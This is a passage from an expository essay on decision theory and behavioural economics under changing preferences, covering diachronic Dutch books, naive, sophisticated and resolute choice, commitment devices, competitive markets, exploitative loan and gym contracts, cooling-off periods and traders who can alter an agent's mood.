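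Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, sets out the results:

| What happens | Bet on becoming sceptical | Bet on the claim | Tomorrow's sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, claim true | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Sceptical, claim false | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |
| Not sceptical | −1 | Refunded | None | −1 |

The bookmaker profits mainly because the person buys something for 15, changes their mind, and sells it back for 10. The small bet on becoming sceptical covers the bookmaker if the person never changes their mind. Without that bet, the bookmaker would have to wait for the change and might earn nothing, like the trader who bought and sold bets on illness with an anxious agent.

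The philosophers Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that a person who knew the plan could defeat it by refusing today's bets. Brian Skyrms replied that "Seeing it coming does not help", because the bookmaker can return tomorrow anyway. Suppose the bookmaker does so and adds a tiny bonus to each bet. Refusing today's bets wouldn't stop tomorrow's offer, and the person would only lose the bonuses. Rabinowicz notes that they don't need to reason backwards to see this. As long as today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's, today's bets improve their prospects by the amount of the bonuses, whatever they do tomorrow.

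Zollman and Dorst give a more recent example with a coin. An agent thinks today that heads and tails are equally likely. She expects that if the coin lands heads, she will know it tomorrow, and that if it lands tails, she will still consider the chances even. Her confidence in heads is 50% today, but she expects it to average 75% tomorrow. A bookmaker buys a $1 bet on heads from her today for 50 cents. If she still prices such a bet at 50 cents tomorrow, the coin must have landed tails, and the bookmaker sells her two more. She loses 50 cents either way. If she knows her own beliefs at each moment but can't keep them stable, she loses even to a bookmaker who must fix all the offers in advance.

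Christensen's person would knowingly accept a certain loss as insurance against their own later judgement. There is a one in five chance that tomorrow they will sell for 10 a bet that is worth 15 by their present beliefs. That would be an expected loss of 5, so the risk costs them 1 on average whether or not they bet today. Today's bets replace it with a certain loss of 1. The calm ticket holder pays a fee for the same reason. If it has a one in five chance of being anxious tomorrow, when the trader's offer would lead it to lose 5 by its calm ranking, it will pay up to 1 to have the offer withdrawn.

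## Can foresight, commitment or a firm plan protect the agent?

Foresight stops the ticket holder from paying for round trips, but it also leads the holder to pay a trader to withdraw an offer. If the holder could stick to a decision to keep its ticket, it would make neither payment. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a rational agent can do this. Most of their examples concern impatience, where the agent's preferences change with the date, but much of the argument also applies to hunger and anxiety.

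### Strotz's problem

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined someone who works out the best way to spread their spending over time and can reconsider later. He asked whether they would follow the plan even if their means and desires turned out exactly as they expected.

Whether a person keeps to a plan depends on why they give a future pleasure the weight they do. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason applies equally in August and September. But if they care less about the champagne because it is a month away, it will matter more to them as the date approaches, and they may want to change the plan. Strotz showed that a person will keep to their plan if they discount all delays at one constant rate, because the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957.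 If the rate varies with the length of the delay, they will generally depart from the plan.

Strotz called people spendthrifts if they don't foresee that their preferences will change and keep making plans they later break. Those who foresee the change can bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

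In 1968 the economist Robert Pollak contrasted naive choice with sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts its later choices by reasoning backwards from the last one. In 1976 Peter Hammond applied the contrast to a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but who, once started, would rather continue. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which the agent adopts a plan and follows it even when the agent would otherwise choose differently.

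### Ten tomorrow or fifteen the day after

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simple pattern of preferences that makes an agent break its plans. The agent gives an immediate reward a weight of 1, and rewards after one, two and three days weights of βδ, βδ² and βδ³. If β = 1/2 and δ = 1, every delayed reward counts for half, as in the earlier example of fruit and chocolate.

It is Monday, and the agent can have 10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 5 and 7.5, so it plans to wait for the 15. On Tuesday it values the immediate 10 at 10 and the 15 still at 7.5, so it prefers the 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar pattern in someone who always intends to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence each time a chance to save arrives.

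| Approach | What the agent does | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to wait, then takes the 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Sophisticated | Expects to take the 10, and does | 5 | 10 |
| Binds itself for a fee of 2 on Monday | Waits for the 15 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Resolute | Plans to wait, and does | 7.5 | 7.5 |

(The last column leaves out the fee, which the agent has already paid by Tuesday.)

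Foresight makes no difference here, because the agent cannot act on its prediction on Monday. Taking the 10 is not a dominated outcome, since the agent prefers it on Tuesday. Paying 2 to wait is dominated, because the agent could have waited without paying.

### What foresight costs

Suppose the agent can also take 6 on Monday and give up the later rewards. A naive agent declines the 6 because it expects to get the 15, which it values at 7.5. A sophisticated agent knows that it would take the 10 on Tuesday, which is worth only 5 to it on Monday, so it takes the 6. Foresight has helped by Monday's ranking. But on Sunday, when all three rewards were still in the future, the agent valued them at 3, 5 and 7.5, so by Sunday's ranking the sophisticated agent gets the worst of the three.

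Sometimes foresight leads to an outcome that is worse by every ranking. Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone deciding how many episodes of a television show to watch during a coffee break. Before the break they prefer one episode to none, and none to two, because two would leave their work unfinished. After the first episode they prefer two to one, and one to none. Later their original ranking returns. If they are sophisticated, they foresee that one episode would lead to two, so they watch nothing, although they prefer one episode to none at every point. Like the ticket holder that turned down free money, they end up with a dominated outcome.

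Foresight does not necessarily make impatient people save more. People who know they will overspend later have a reason to save more, because they will otherwise run short, but also a reason to save less, because they will waste part of what they save. Pollak found that these effects cancel out if utility is the logarithm of spending, so naive and sophisticated people save the same share of their wealth.

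In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) extend this result to utility functions of the form c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where c is spending and a higher θ means a stronger dislike of uneven spending over time. If plans would otherwise change, the sophisticated person saves more than the naive one when θ is above 1 and less when it is below 1, whatever the pattern of discounting. Teaching people about their own impatience could therefore make some save less. The rule breaks down for people with risky wages or limits on borrowing.

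Foresight can also lead to self-fulfilling distrust. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He works late because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he went to bed early, and the late nights then spoil his days. In the post's formal example, the agent is locally rational, meaning that its choice at each time is the best one given what it then expects of its later selves. Those expectations are correct and all the selves want the same thing, yet the agent still does badly. Distrust can therefore persist without any change in preferences, although changing preferences give the agent a better reason for it.

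The impatient agent can fall into the same trap. Suppose every day brings a new choice between 10 at once and 15 a day later, with no known last day. By today's ranking, the agent loses 2.5 by waiting today, since it gives up 10 for something worth 7.5. It gains 2.5 each time it waits on a later day, since the later 15 is worth 7.5 to it now and the later 10 is worth 5. If waiting today would lead it to wait at least twice more, it comes out ahead. But if it expects to give in later whatever it does now, it should give in now, and its expectation will be correct.

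Both patterns can sustain themselves. This fits the psychologist George Ainslie's account of willpower as a bargain over time, in which people who have resisted temptation before can predict that they will resist it again. The bargain would fail if the agent knew which day was the last. The agent would take the 10 on that day, because no later choices would depend on it, and by reasoning backwards it would then lose the incentive to wait on any earlier day.

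### Paying to be bound

On Monday the agent would pay up to 2.5 for a lock that forced it to wait for the 15. It would pay up to 5 if the fee came out of the 15 on Wednesday, because it would then count the fee at half. Impatience can also stop the agent from buying a lock. On Sunday it plans to pay 4 for one on Monday, since half of 15 − 4 is 5.5, which is more than the 5 it expects without a lock. On Monday the fee is immediate, so the lock is worth 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 and the agent doesn't buy it.

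A penalty can be cheaper than a lock, because the agent never pays a penalty that deters it. If taking the 10 on Tuesday carried a penalty of 3, the agent would wait. A compulsory delay would also work. If the agent had to request the 10 a day in advance, it would decide on Monday, when it prefers to wait.

David Laibson studies such a delay, in which people hold savings in an asset they must start selling one period before they receive the money. Easier borrowing undermines this protection, because people can spend at once and repay later. Laibson suggests that financial innovation may have lowered American saving rates in this way, and that it can leave people worse off by giving them too much access to their money. Many people seem to want less access. For example, Schelling, in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, mentions "Christmas saving" accounts, which commit customers to weekly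 deposits until a date in November.

Two experiments in the Philippines measured demand for such restrictions. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) had a bank offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had set. About 28% opened one. A year later, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group.

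Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, their pass rate rose by about 27 points. The effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. Commitment can evidently help, but most people in both experiments turned it down.

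If an agent has moods, the choice it locks in also depends on its mood at the time. A ticket holder would lock in A when calm and B when anxious, and we can't tell from either choice which ticket the agent ought to have.

### Six ways to keep to a plan

A resolute agent gets the benefit of the lock without paying for it. It waits for the 15, or watches one episode and goes back to work. A resolute ticket holder keeps A without paying to have tomorrow's offer withdrawn, which is better by both of its rankings than paying to keep A.

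McClennen's case for resolve rests on improvements like these. He recommends keeping to a plan when the agent, at every point, ranks the result at least as high as the result of sophisticated choice. This covers the ticket holder and the television watcher, but not the plain choice between 10 and 15, where the agent does better by Tuesday's ranking if it gives in.

Gustafsson argues that resolve seems plausible only until someone explains how it works. He finds six versions in the literature and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments.

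| Version | How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan although it prefers not to | Choosing against one's own overall preference is irrational |
| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it must give up its preferences to escape the pump, they seem irrational |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to depart from the plan | Adopting a plan doesn't remove the ability to break it |
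| Second-order | It has a higher-level preference for being steadfast | This already belongs among its ordinary preferences, which should cover everything it cares about |
| Fine-grained | It values an outcome more if it got there by keeping to the plan | Caring about a plan for its own sake is irrational |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | This doesn't help an agent that prefers to deviate, and without a preference either way, deviating isn't irrational |

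Gustafsson has a further objection to revision and constraint. If an agent can change its preferences or abilities at will, the description of its choices should include that option. We can then imagine a case in which using the option costs more than the trader charges, so the agent will pay the trader.

### When the ranking really changes

Gustafsson argues against an agent whose preferences are circular but constant, though some of the objections also apply to an agent whose preferences change. An impatient agent that waits on Tuesday while preferring the 10 is choosing against its current preference, whatever it preferred on Monday. It might reply that the plan has left it better off than having no plan would have, since one episode is better than none. Gustafsson answers that the agent can no longer choose never to have made the plan. It can only follow the plan or break it, and it prefers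 to break it.

The objections to constraint and to second-order preferences still apply, since neither depends on preferences staying constant. The conservative version is no more useful than before, because an anxious ticket holder definitely prefers B.

The objection to revision is weaker for the ticket holder. An agent with circular preferences can escape only by giving up at least one of them, which suggests that something was wrong with holding them all at once. The ticket holder only has to make its rankings agree. Each ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so if its escape counts against anything, it counts against the change from one ranking to another, which the axioms don't forbid.

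One step in the case against the fine-grained version doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences change. Suppose an agent with circular preferences plans to keep A and is later tempted to swap it for C. Gustafsson points out that, setting the plan itself aside, the agent already preferred C to A when it made the plan. But the impatient agent preferred on Monday that it should wait on Tuesday, so its plan expressed what it wanted at the time. That leaves Gustafsson's claim that the reasons for adopting a plan are no longer relevant when the time comes to act on it. It is harder to settle whether that is true of an agent that has changed its mind.

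### Does an earlier preference still count?

Thoma considers two attempts to show that the television watcher has a reason to stop after one episode. David Gauthier argued that we should judge ways of making decisions by how well they serve a person's preferences, and judge each action by whether it follows from the best one. On this view, someone tempted by a second episode should stop, because keeping their resolution leaves them better off than never having made it.

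Thoma objects that there is no fixed standard for which way of deciding is best. Before the first episode, the best way is one that leads to stopping, but after that episode it is one that leads to watching another. Gauthier also suggested that a tempted person usually still wants to resist similar temptations in future, and should follow a rule that treats all such cases alike. But at that moment the person would prefer a rule with an exception for today.

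McClennen's argument treats a person's time slices as partners who all gain by cooperating. Thoma thinks this faces a dilemma, and illustrates it with two farmers who could help each other with the harvest. If time slices are like separate people, the later one never agreed to cooperate, like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested half the field unasked, and who has no instrumental reason to return the favour. If the time slices are one person, that person has changed their mind, like a farmer who was promised help but no longer wants it, and it would be bizarre for the neighbour to insist on helping.

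Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, tries to escape the dilemma by distinguishing a time slice from the person who persists over time. Gold's example is someone who wants one biscuit with their coffee but will want another after eating it. The slice that has just eaten the first biscuit can ask what it should do now, and the answer is to eat another. But it can also ask, as a member of a team might, what the person should do over time and what its own part in that is, and then the answer is to stop. Later slices may override the preferences of earlier ones, as Thoma says, but this doesn't change what is best for the person.

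A plan can be worth making even if not every slice thinks this way. In our example, an agent that turns down 6 on Monday will get 15 if Tuesday's slice acts for the person and 10 if it doesn't. If ω is the probability that Tuesday's slice acts for the person, turning down the 6 is worth 5 + 2.5ω on Monday, so it is the better choice when ω is above 0.4. Gold adds that remembering a plan may make a slice more likely to identify with the person.

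Gold admits that this doesn't explain why a slice ought to identify with the person. Instrumental reasoning takes an agent's ends as given, and the slice and the person have different ends, so it is rational for the slice to give in and for the person to resist. Someone who appeals to the greater benefit of the whole also has to explain why the whole should be one person rather than a family or all of humanity. Gold thinks the reason must come from outside instrumental reasoning, perhaps from our need to pursue projects that last for years, or from the value of governing ourselves.

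The account also assumes that the person has a ranking of their own. This assumption seems reasonable in the biscuit case, where the craving is brief and regret follows. It is less clearly reasonable for a ticket holder who is calm half the time and anxious the other half.

Thoma suggests that we stop assuming preferences settle what is rational. A tempted person's underlying desires may still favour stopping after one episode, and their preference may briefly misrepresent those desires. Resisting is then rational for the ordinary reason that it gets them what they want. But we can't assume that the brief preference is always the mistaken one. A woman who has resolved to give birth without an epidural may ask for one during labour, and her request may express what she cares about better than the resolution did.

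Thoma also mentions a special case that may fit the ticket holder better. A person's underlying desires might permit either of two rankings without favouring one. Switching between the rankings could then lead to an outcome that is worse by both, which would give the person a reason to pick one and keep to it. If the calm and anxious rankings are equally legitimate, the ticket holder has this reason for resolve, but it doesn't settle which ticket to keep.

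### Changing tastes without a change of plan

Sometimes the agent doesn't need resolve, because its changing tastes lead to the same behaviour as stable ones would. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) study a person who divides a sum of money among three periods, knows all the prices in advance, and has different tastes in the second period. They call a plan effectively consistent if naive choice, sophisticated choice and a single unchanging utility function would all lead to it.

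Suppose someone with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has 100 to spend over three periods, at equal prices, and their utility is the logarithm of spending. In the first period they maximize ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so they plan to spend 50, 25 and 25. In the second period they maximize ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so they divide the remaining 50 into about 33.3 and 16.7. Foreseeing this wouldn't change what they spend, because they would still want to spend half at the start. Someone with the fixed utility function ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃ would also spend 50, 33.3 and 16.7, but would have planned those amounts from the beginning.

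Selden and Wei prove that either of two conditions is sufficient:

- The first-period utility is f₁(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃) and the second-period utility is f₂(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃). The functions f₁ and f₂ can differ, but g must be the same in both. Spending in the first period then doesn't depend on later prices.
- The first-period utility is f(c₁) + g₁(c₂) + c₃ and the second-period utility is g₂(c₂) + c₃. Any change from g₁ to g₂ then only moves money between the second period and the third.

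Both results also assume that the functions are suitably smooth and curved. In each case, the change in tastes affects how the person divides what is left, but not how much they spend at the start. Selden and Wei don't know whether effective consistency is possible under other conditions when tastes change.

They also say that someone with an effectively consistent plan can't be manipulated into making themselves poorer in a market setting. The market matters. Suppose the person with logarithmic utility chooses naively, has no market to trade in, and holds claims to 33.3 in the second period and 16.7 in the third. In the first period they would trade these privately for 24 in each period, because they want a more even split. In the second period they would exchange those claims for 31 and 15, leaving them with less in both periods than they had at the start. If they could trade at equal market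 prices, they would have no reason to accept the private trader's terms and would lose nothing by changing their mind.

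## Do sellers profit from people whose preferences shift?

A seller without competitors can profit from a customer's changing preferences. Competition usually prevents a series of trades from leaving such customers with less of everything, but they can still make trades that every one of their selves regrets. Competition also does little to protect customers who misjudge how they will behave later.

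Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example of how competition protects people. Someone who thinks an apple will save their life might value it at $10 million but will pay the ordinary price because many farmers sell apples. If they think only one farm's apples will save them, that farmer can charge them a fortune.

### One seller or many

Laibson then considers a naive consumer with claims to 3 units of consumption in the first period, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Utility is the logarithm of consumption, and the consumer gives utility in any future period half the weight of present utility.

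In the first period, the consumer gives the second and third periods equal weight, so wants equal amounts in both. A monopolist offers this split on terms the consumer only just accepts, and keeps about 0.17 units. When the second period arrives, the consumer wants twice as much then as in the third. The monopolist makes another barely acceptable offer and keeps another 0.16 units.

| | Claims after trading with a monopolist | Claims after trading with competing sellers |
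|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The monopolist leaves the consumer with less in every period. Competing sellers would undercut each other until they exchanged claims one for one. The consumer would still trade half a unit from the second period to the third and then trade it back, but would lose nothing.

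A sophisticated consumer with the same claims loses nothing, even to the monopolist. The claims already give the consumer's second-period self the two-to-one split it wants, so there is no later trade to pay to prevent. The sophisticated ticket holder, by contrast, paid to have an offer withdrawn because its anxious self would want to swap the ticket.

### Why competition prevents Dutch books

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that strictly reduces their endowment. Consumers can have any beliefs about their own future behaviour. Their preferences can change between periods but must be time-separable, meaning that utility is a sum of terms, one for each date's consumption. As Selden and Wei explain, the theorem also assumes that more consumption is always better, that each extra unit adds less utility than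 the one before, and that everyone knows the present and future prices, which stay fixed.

At fixed prices, people exchange things of equal value, so trading cannot change what a consumer's claims are worth. Someone who ended up with less in one period and no more in any other would have claims worth less than before, which could happen only if they threw something away.

Laibson and Yariv give an example of preferences that are not time-separable, in which a consumer does want to throw something away. The first-period self cares only about consumption in the third period, c₃. The second-period self maximizes ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is one half, all prices are equal, and the consumer has 0.8 units. If the first-period self passes on all 0.8, the second-period self consumes 0.6 and saves only 0.2. If it passes on 0.5, the second-period self saves all of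 it. The first-period self therefore does best to throw away 0.3. If it consumed the 0.3 instead, the second-period self would save nothing.

If preferences are time-separable in the way the theorem assumes, a second-period self with more wealth would consume more in both remaining periods, so the first-period self would have no reason to waste anything.

The accounting doesn't depend on why preferences change, so it should also apply to moods, as long as the moods don't affect prices. If many traders offered to swap the holder's tickets, competition would push the fee down from 1 to the traders' cost per swap. The holder might still swap at every change of mood, but would pay only that cost each time.

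### Worse off at fair prices

Consumers can end up worse off without losing any of their endowment's value. Suppose Laibson's consumer starts with claims to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three periods and can exchange them one for one. Whether naive or sophisticated, the consumer ends up with 3, 2 and 1. These claims are worth as much as the original ones, so there is no Dutch book and no seller has made a profit. But all three selves would have preferred the original claims, so the outcome is dominated.

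A sophisticated consumer foresees this and trades anyway. If the first-period self kept its claims, the second-period self would still move consumption forward, leaving 2.5, 2.33 and 1.17. The first-period self likes that even less than 3, 2 and 1.

A binding contract that kept the original claims in place would solve the problem, but Laibson lists several obstacles. The contract would have to allow for unexpected events. Only sophisticated consumers would buy it, and it would fail if another firm helped them get out of it. It would also be risky for anyone who might make a mistake, because they couldn't reverse the mistake.

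Transaction costs can make Dutch books possible again. Suppose the naive consumer who starts with 3, 2 and 1 in the three periods pays a fee of 0.05 for each of the two trades that cancel out. The consumer ends up with less in every period, about 2.98, 1.95 and 0.98. A sophisticated consumer wouldn't make either trade. This fits an earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), which concludes that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people have wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour.

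### A loan for people who expect to repay early

Wrong beliefs matter even more when sellers can design contracts around them. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, describes a credit model that Heidhues and Köszegi published in 2010. A borrower signs a contract, receives the money, and repays it in one or two later periods. When signing, they give both repayments equal weight. When the first repayment is due, they give the second only a fraction β of the weight they give the first.

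Suppose that β is one half, the interest rate is zero, and repaying x in any period gives the borrower a disutility of x²/2. At signing, a loan of c with repayments of q and then r is worth c − q²/2 − r²/2 to the borrower. Competition keeps lenders' profits at zero.

A sophisticated borrower chooses a loan of 2, repaid in two fixed installments of 1. The borrower ranks this loan highest at signing, and the fixed schedule prevents them from delaying repayment.

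A naive borrower receives a different offer. The lender provides 3 and lets the borrower repay either 1.73 in the first repayment period and nothing more, or 1 and then 2. The first option is very cheap, and a borrower who expects to be patient plans to take it. When the time comes, repaying 1.73 has a disutility of 1.5. Repaying 1 and then 2 has a disutility of ½ + ½ × 2, which is also 1.5, so a tiny discount is enough to make the borrower choose the slower option.

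| | Fixed schedule | Choice of schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 2 | 3 |
| Repayments the borrower expects to make | 1, then 1 | 1.73, then 0 |
| Repayments the borrower makes | 1, then 1 | 1, then 2 |
| Value the borrower expects at signing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Value the borrower gets, by the same ranking | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lender's profit | 0 | 0 |

The lender would lose 1.27 if the borrower repaid early, but knows this won't happen. Competition forces the lender to return the extra repayments to the borrower as a larger loan, so the lender makes no profit from the mistake. The borrower loses because they borrow too much and repay too late. If β were 0.4, a lender using the same design would offer 3.5, and the borrower would be better off with no loan.

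The borrower's mistake can be very small. Someone who expects to count the second repayment at 0.51 of its full cost, but will actually count it at 0.50, still expects to repay early. Heidhues and colleagues point out that this borrower would do better if lenders could offer only one-period loans, because the borrower would then predict their own repayments almost correctly. Allowing longer contracts helps fully sophisticated borrowers but can hurt those who misjudge themselves only slightly.

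A seller could design a similar contract around moods. Suppose all ticket buyers are calm when they buy A, but half become anxious just before it pays out, and none of them expects this. Sellers could charge the anxious buyers just under 4 to swap A for B, and competition would lead sellers to take nearly 2 off the original price for everyone. Buyers who became anxious would therefore subsidize those who stayed calm.

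### Why rivals don't fix the problem

An honest lender could offer the fixed schedule, but a naive borrower would turn it down because they expect a value of 1 from it and 1.5 from the other loan. To win them over, the lender would have to convince them that they are wrong about themselves.

Laibson uses a model of bank fees, developed with Xavier Gabaix, to explain why even that may not be profitable. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers are naive and each run up $80 in unexpected fees, while the other half are sophisticated and avoid the fees through effort worth $10 to them. Competition lowers the price of an account to $60. Naive customers then pay $140 in total, and sophisticated customers bear a total cost of $70, including their effort.

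A new bank could advertise the hidden fees and offer an account for a flat $100. But the customers it educated would stay at the old bank and avoid the fees, which would cost them only $70. The new bank would gain no customers, so it has no reason to educate them. The naive customers' losses go mainly to the customers who avoid the fees, which gives those customers a reason to keep using the banks that charge them.

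Banks can profit from naive customers if something stops prices from falling far enough. Suppose all the real customers are naive and pay $120 in unexpected fees. Competition would push the price to minus $20, so banks would pay people to open accounts. Heidhues and colleagues note that people with no interest in an account would open one for the money and avoid the fees. If banks stop at a price of zero for this reason, they keep $20 per customer. A limit on hidden fees would then help customers directly, since banks would have some profit to absorb the lost fees.

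Sellers may also face customers who differ in how well they predict changes in their own preferences. In 2006, Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler found that a monopolist who can't tell these customers apart earns the most by offering commitment to the more sophisticated ones and exploitative contracts to the more naive ones.

### Paying not to go to the gym

*Contract Design and Self Control* (2004), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, concludes that inconsistent preferences harm consumers in these markets only if the consumers are naive. It predicts that firms will charge less than cost for each use of something whose drawbacks come before its benefits, such as a gym, and more than cost when the benefits come first, as with credit card purchases. It also predicts that firms will make switching harder and charge fees late in the contract. Gyms fit the first prediction, since many charge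 a monthly fee and nothing per visit.

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members could pay by the month, by the year, or by the visit, at $100 for ten visits. Those paying a full monthly fee of more than $70 went so seldom in their first six months that each visit cost them $17.27 on average. About 80% of them would have saved money by paying for the same visits individually. Over their whole membership, these members spent an average of $1,423 and could have saved $614.

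A sophisticated person might join a gym with no charge per visit as a way to encourage themselves to go, and consider the money well spent. That explains the high cost per visit but not all the other findings. Gym users interviewed at a shopping mall expected to go 9.5 times in the next month, while the clubs' members actually went about 4.2 times. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but the gap is large. An average of 2.3 full months also passed between members' last visit and the end of their contract, although cancelling took only a written note or a trip to the club.

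DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people overestimate their future self-control or efficiency. Forgetfulness could explain the late cancellations, and pressure from sales staff could explain many of the other results. Whatever the cause, automatic renewal seems to have increased the losses. People who started on annual contracts, which expired unless members renewed them, lost nothing on average compared with paying per visit.

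These records don't show whether the clubs made unusually high profits, because competition may have lowered their fees. There is some evidence that firms target customers who are likely to make mistakes. Laibson cites Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar's study of mailed credit card offers, in which issuers offered less educated customers lower introductory rates but much higher late-payment and over-limit fees. These customers may misunderstand the fees rather than their own future behaviour, so this is weaker evidence about changing preferences.

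### Which self does the market serve?

McQuillin and Sugden (2011) argue in *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* that competitive markets give people the most opportunity to get what they want, even if their preferences keep changing.

Sugden, in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, illustrates this with an economy of identical people who each start with one unit of money and one of wine, to use over two periods. In the first period, they give money three times as much weight as wine and expect to feel the same later, but in the second the weights are reversed.

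If nobody plans ahead for these people, a unit of wine costs a third of a unit of money in the first period and 3 in the second, and everyone consumes half a unit of each good in each period. Because the people are identical, they don't trade with one another and lose nothing. But anyone who sold wine early and bought it back later would lose heavily, which is why Laibson and Yariv's assumption that prices are known and fixed matters.

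Suppose there are also traders who foresee the change in taste. They buy wine early and sell it later, and competition among them brings the price to 1 in both periods, leaving them no profit. Each person then consumes 0.75 of money and 0.25 of wine in the first period, and 0.25 of money and 0.75 of wine in the second. In effect, the first-period self has sold half a unit of wine to the second-period self.

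However, people do worse with the traders than without them if everything they end up consuming is judged by the first ranking (the average utilities are about −0.84 with the traders and about −0.69 without). McQuillin and Sugden avoid this conclusion by making each self responsible only for its own decisions. The first-period self cares about the money and wine it passes on, but what happens to them afterwards is for the second-period self to decide. The person as a whole wants whatever each self wants when it makes its choice.

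On this view, nobody in a competitive market can complain that they missed an exchange that others would have accepted. Any bundle they wanted but couldn't get must have cost more than their endowment was worth. For them to get it, someone else would have had to accept a bundle worth less than their own endowment, and nobody would agree to that when they could trade at market prices. This reasoning is similar to the accounting that rules out Dutch books. Neither shows whether people will be glad of their choices later.

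Christian Schubert objects in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that this approach has no place for people who want to restrain themselves. In his reply, also titled *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden says he thinks such people are exceptional, but accepts that markets can't be relied on to give them what they want. Firms will sell people ways to restrain themselves, but will also sell them ways to escape those restraints. Self-restraint may therefore work only if the law forbids some deals that both sides would accept.

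That concession seems right, though it may apply to more people than Sugden suggests. Naive borrowers never ask for restraint, because they don't expect to need it. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, instead asks whether the self that gains from a ban could compensate the self that loses. This test can justify banning a vice, but only for people who can't borrow as much as they would like.

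### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is the time after a purchase when the buyer can still cancel it. Suppose the ticket holder, while anxious, pays 1 to swap A for B and can cancel tomorrow for a full refund. If it is calm by then, it cancels and gets back both A and the fee. Without the right to cancel, it would have paid another 1 to swap back.

A cooling-off period has to last longer than the mood that prompted the decision. A shopper who orders a coat on a cold day can return it after the weather warms up, if the seller allows enough time. A two-week period would do much less for a naive borrower or a new gym member, who will probably still be optimistic when it ends. They would benefit more from a contract that limits late repayments, or one that expires unless they renew it.

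In Sugden's terms, a cooling-off period takes away an opportunity, because the buyer can no longer agree to a final sale. Sellers may raise their prices to cover the cost of returns, so people who never change their minds could pay more. The right to cancel can also defeat attempts at self-restraint. If the ticket holder buys a lock while calm to make sure it keeps A, then becomes anxious before the cooling-off period ends, it can cancel the lock and swap A for B.

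## What changes when someone else can alter the agent's state?

The sellers in the last two sections profited when the agent's state changed by itself. A seller who can cause the change doesn't have to wait. If a frightening film makes the ticket holder anxious, a trader can show it the film at any time, so the holder's losses no longer depend on how often its mood would change by itself. In experiments, short films alter what people will pay, though usually not by much. Outside influence also raises the question of which changes of state count as manipulation, and it matters for AI systems that can affect the people they serve or whose own goals others can switch.

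### Paying to change the mood

Suppose a trader can switch the ticket holder between calm and anxious at a cost of c per switch, and each mood lasts until the trader changes it. The holder chooses naively and will pay up to 4 for a swap in either mood. If the trader charges f per swap, each switch followed by a swap earns the trader f − c. This is profitable when c is less than f, and because the holder won't pay more than 4, it is never profitable when c is 4 or more. With f = 3 and c = 1, a round trip costs the holder 6, of which the trader spends 2 on changing the holder's mood and keeps 4.

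The trader can sometimes lose money on one swap and still profit from the round trip. Suppose the calm holder would pay up to 6 for A, but the anxious holder would pay only up to 1 for B. A round trip then brings in nearly 7. At c = 3, the two switches cost 6, so the trader profits even though making the holder anxious costs more than the sale of B brings in. If anxiety wears off by itself, the trader pays for only one switch per round trip, so in the original example the trader would profit at any c below 8.

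If a holder becomes anxious on one day a year, a trader who waits for that day and charges 3 per swap earns 6 a year, from one swap each way. A trader who can change the holder's mood for 1 could repeat that round trip ten times in an afternoon and take 60 from the holder. The same would happen to a holder that had never been anxious before. A long record of stable choices is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. We would also need to know whether someone could put it in a state that reverses its ranking, and how much that would cost.

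A holder that foresees this will refuse the round trips, but it may pay to protect its mood. Suppose it is calm and holds A, and the trader can spend 2 tomorrow to make it anxious and then charge it 3 to swap A for B. It would end up with B less 3, which it values today at 3, compared with 10 for A. It would therefore pay up to 7 for a reliable guard against the change. The threat is believable because the trader would earn 1 by carrying it out.

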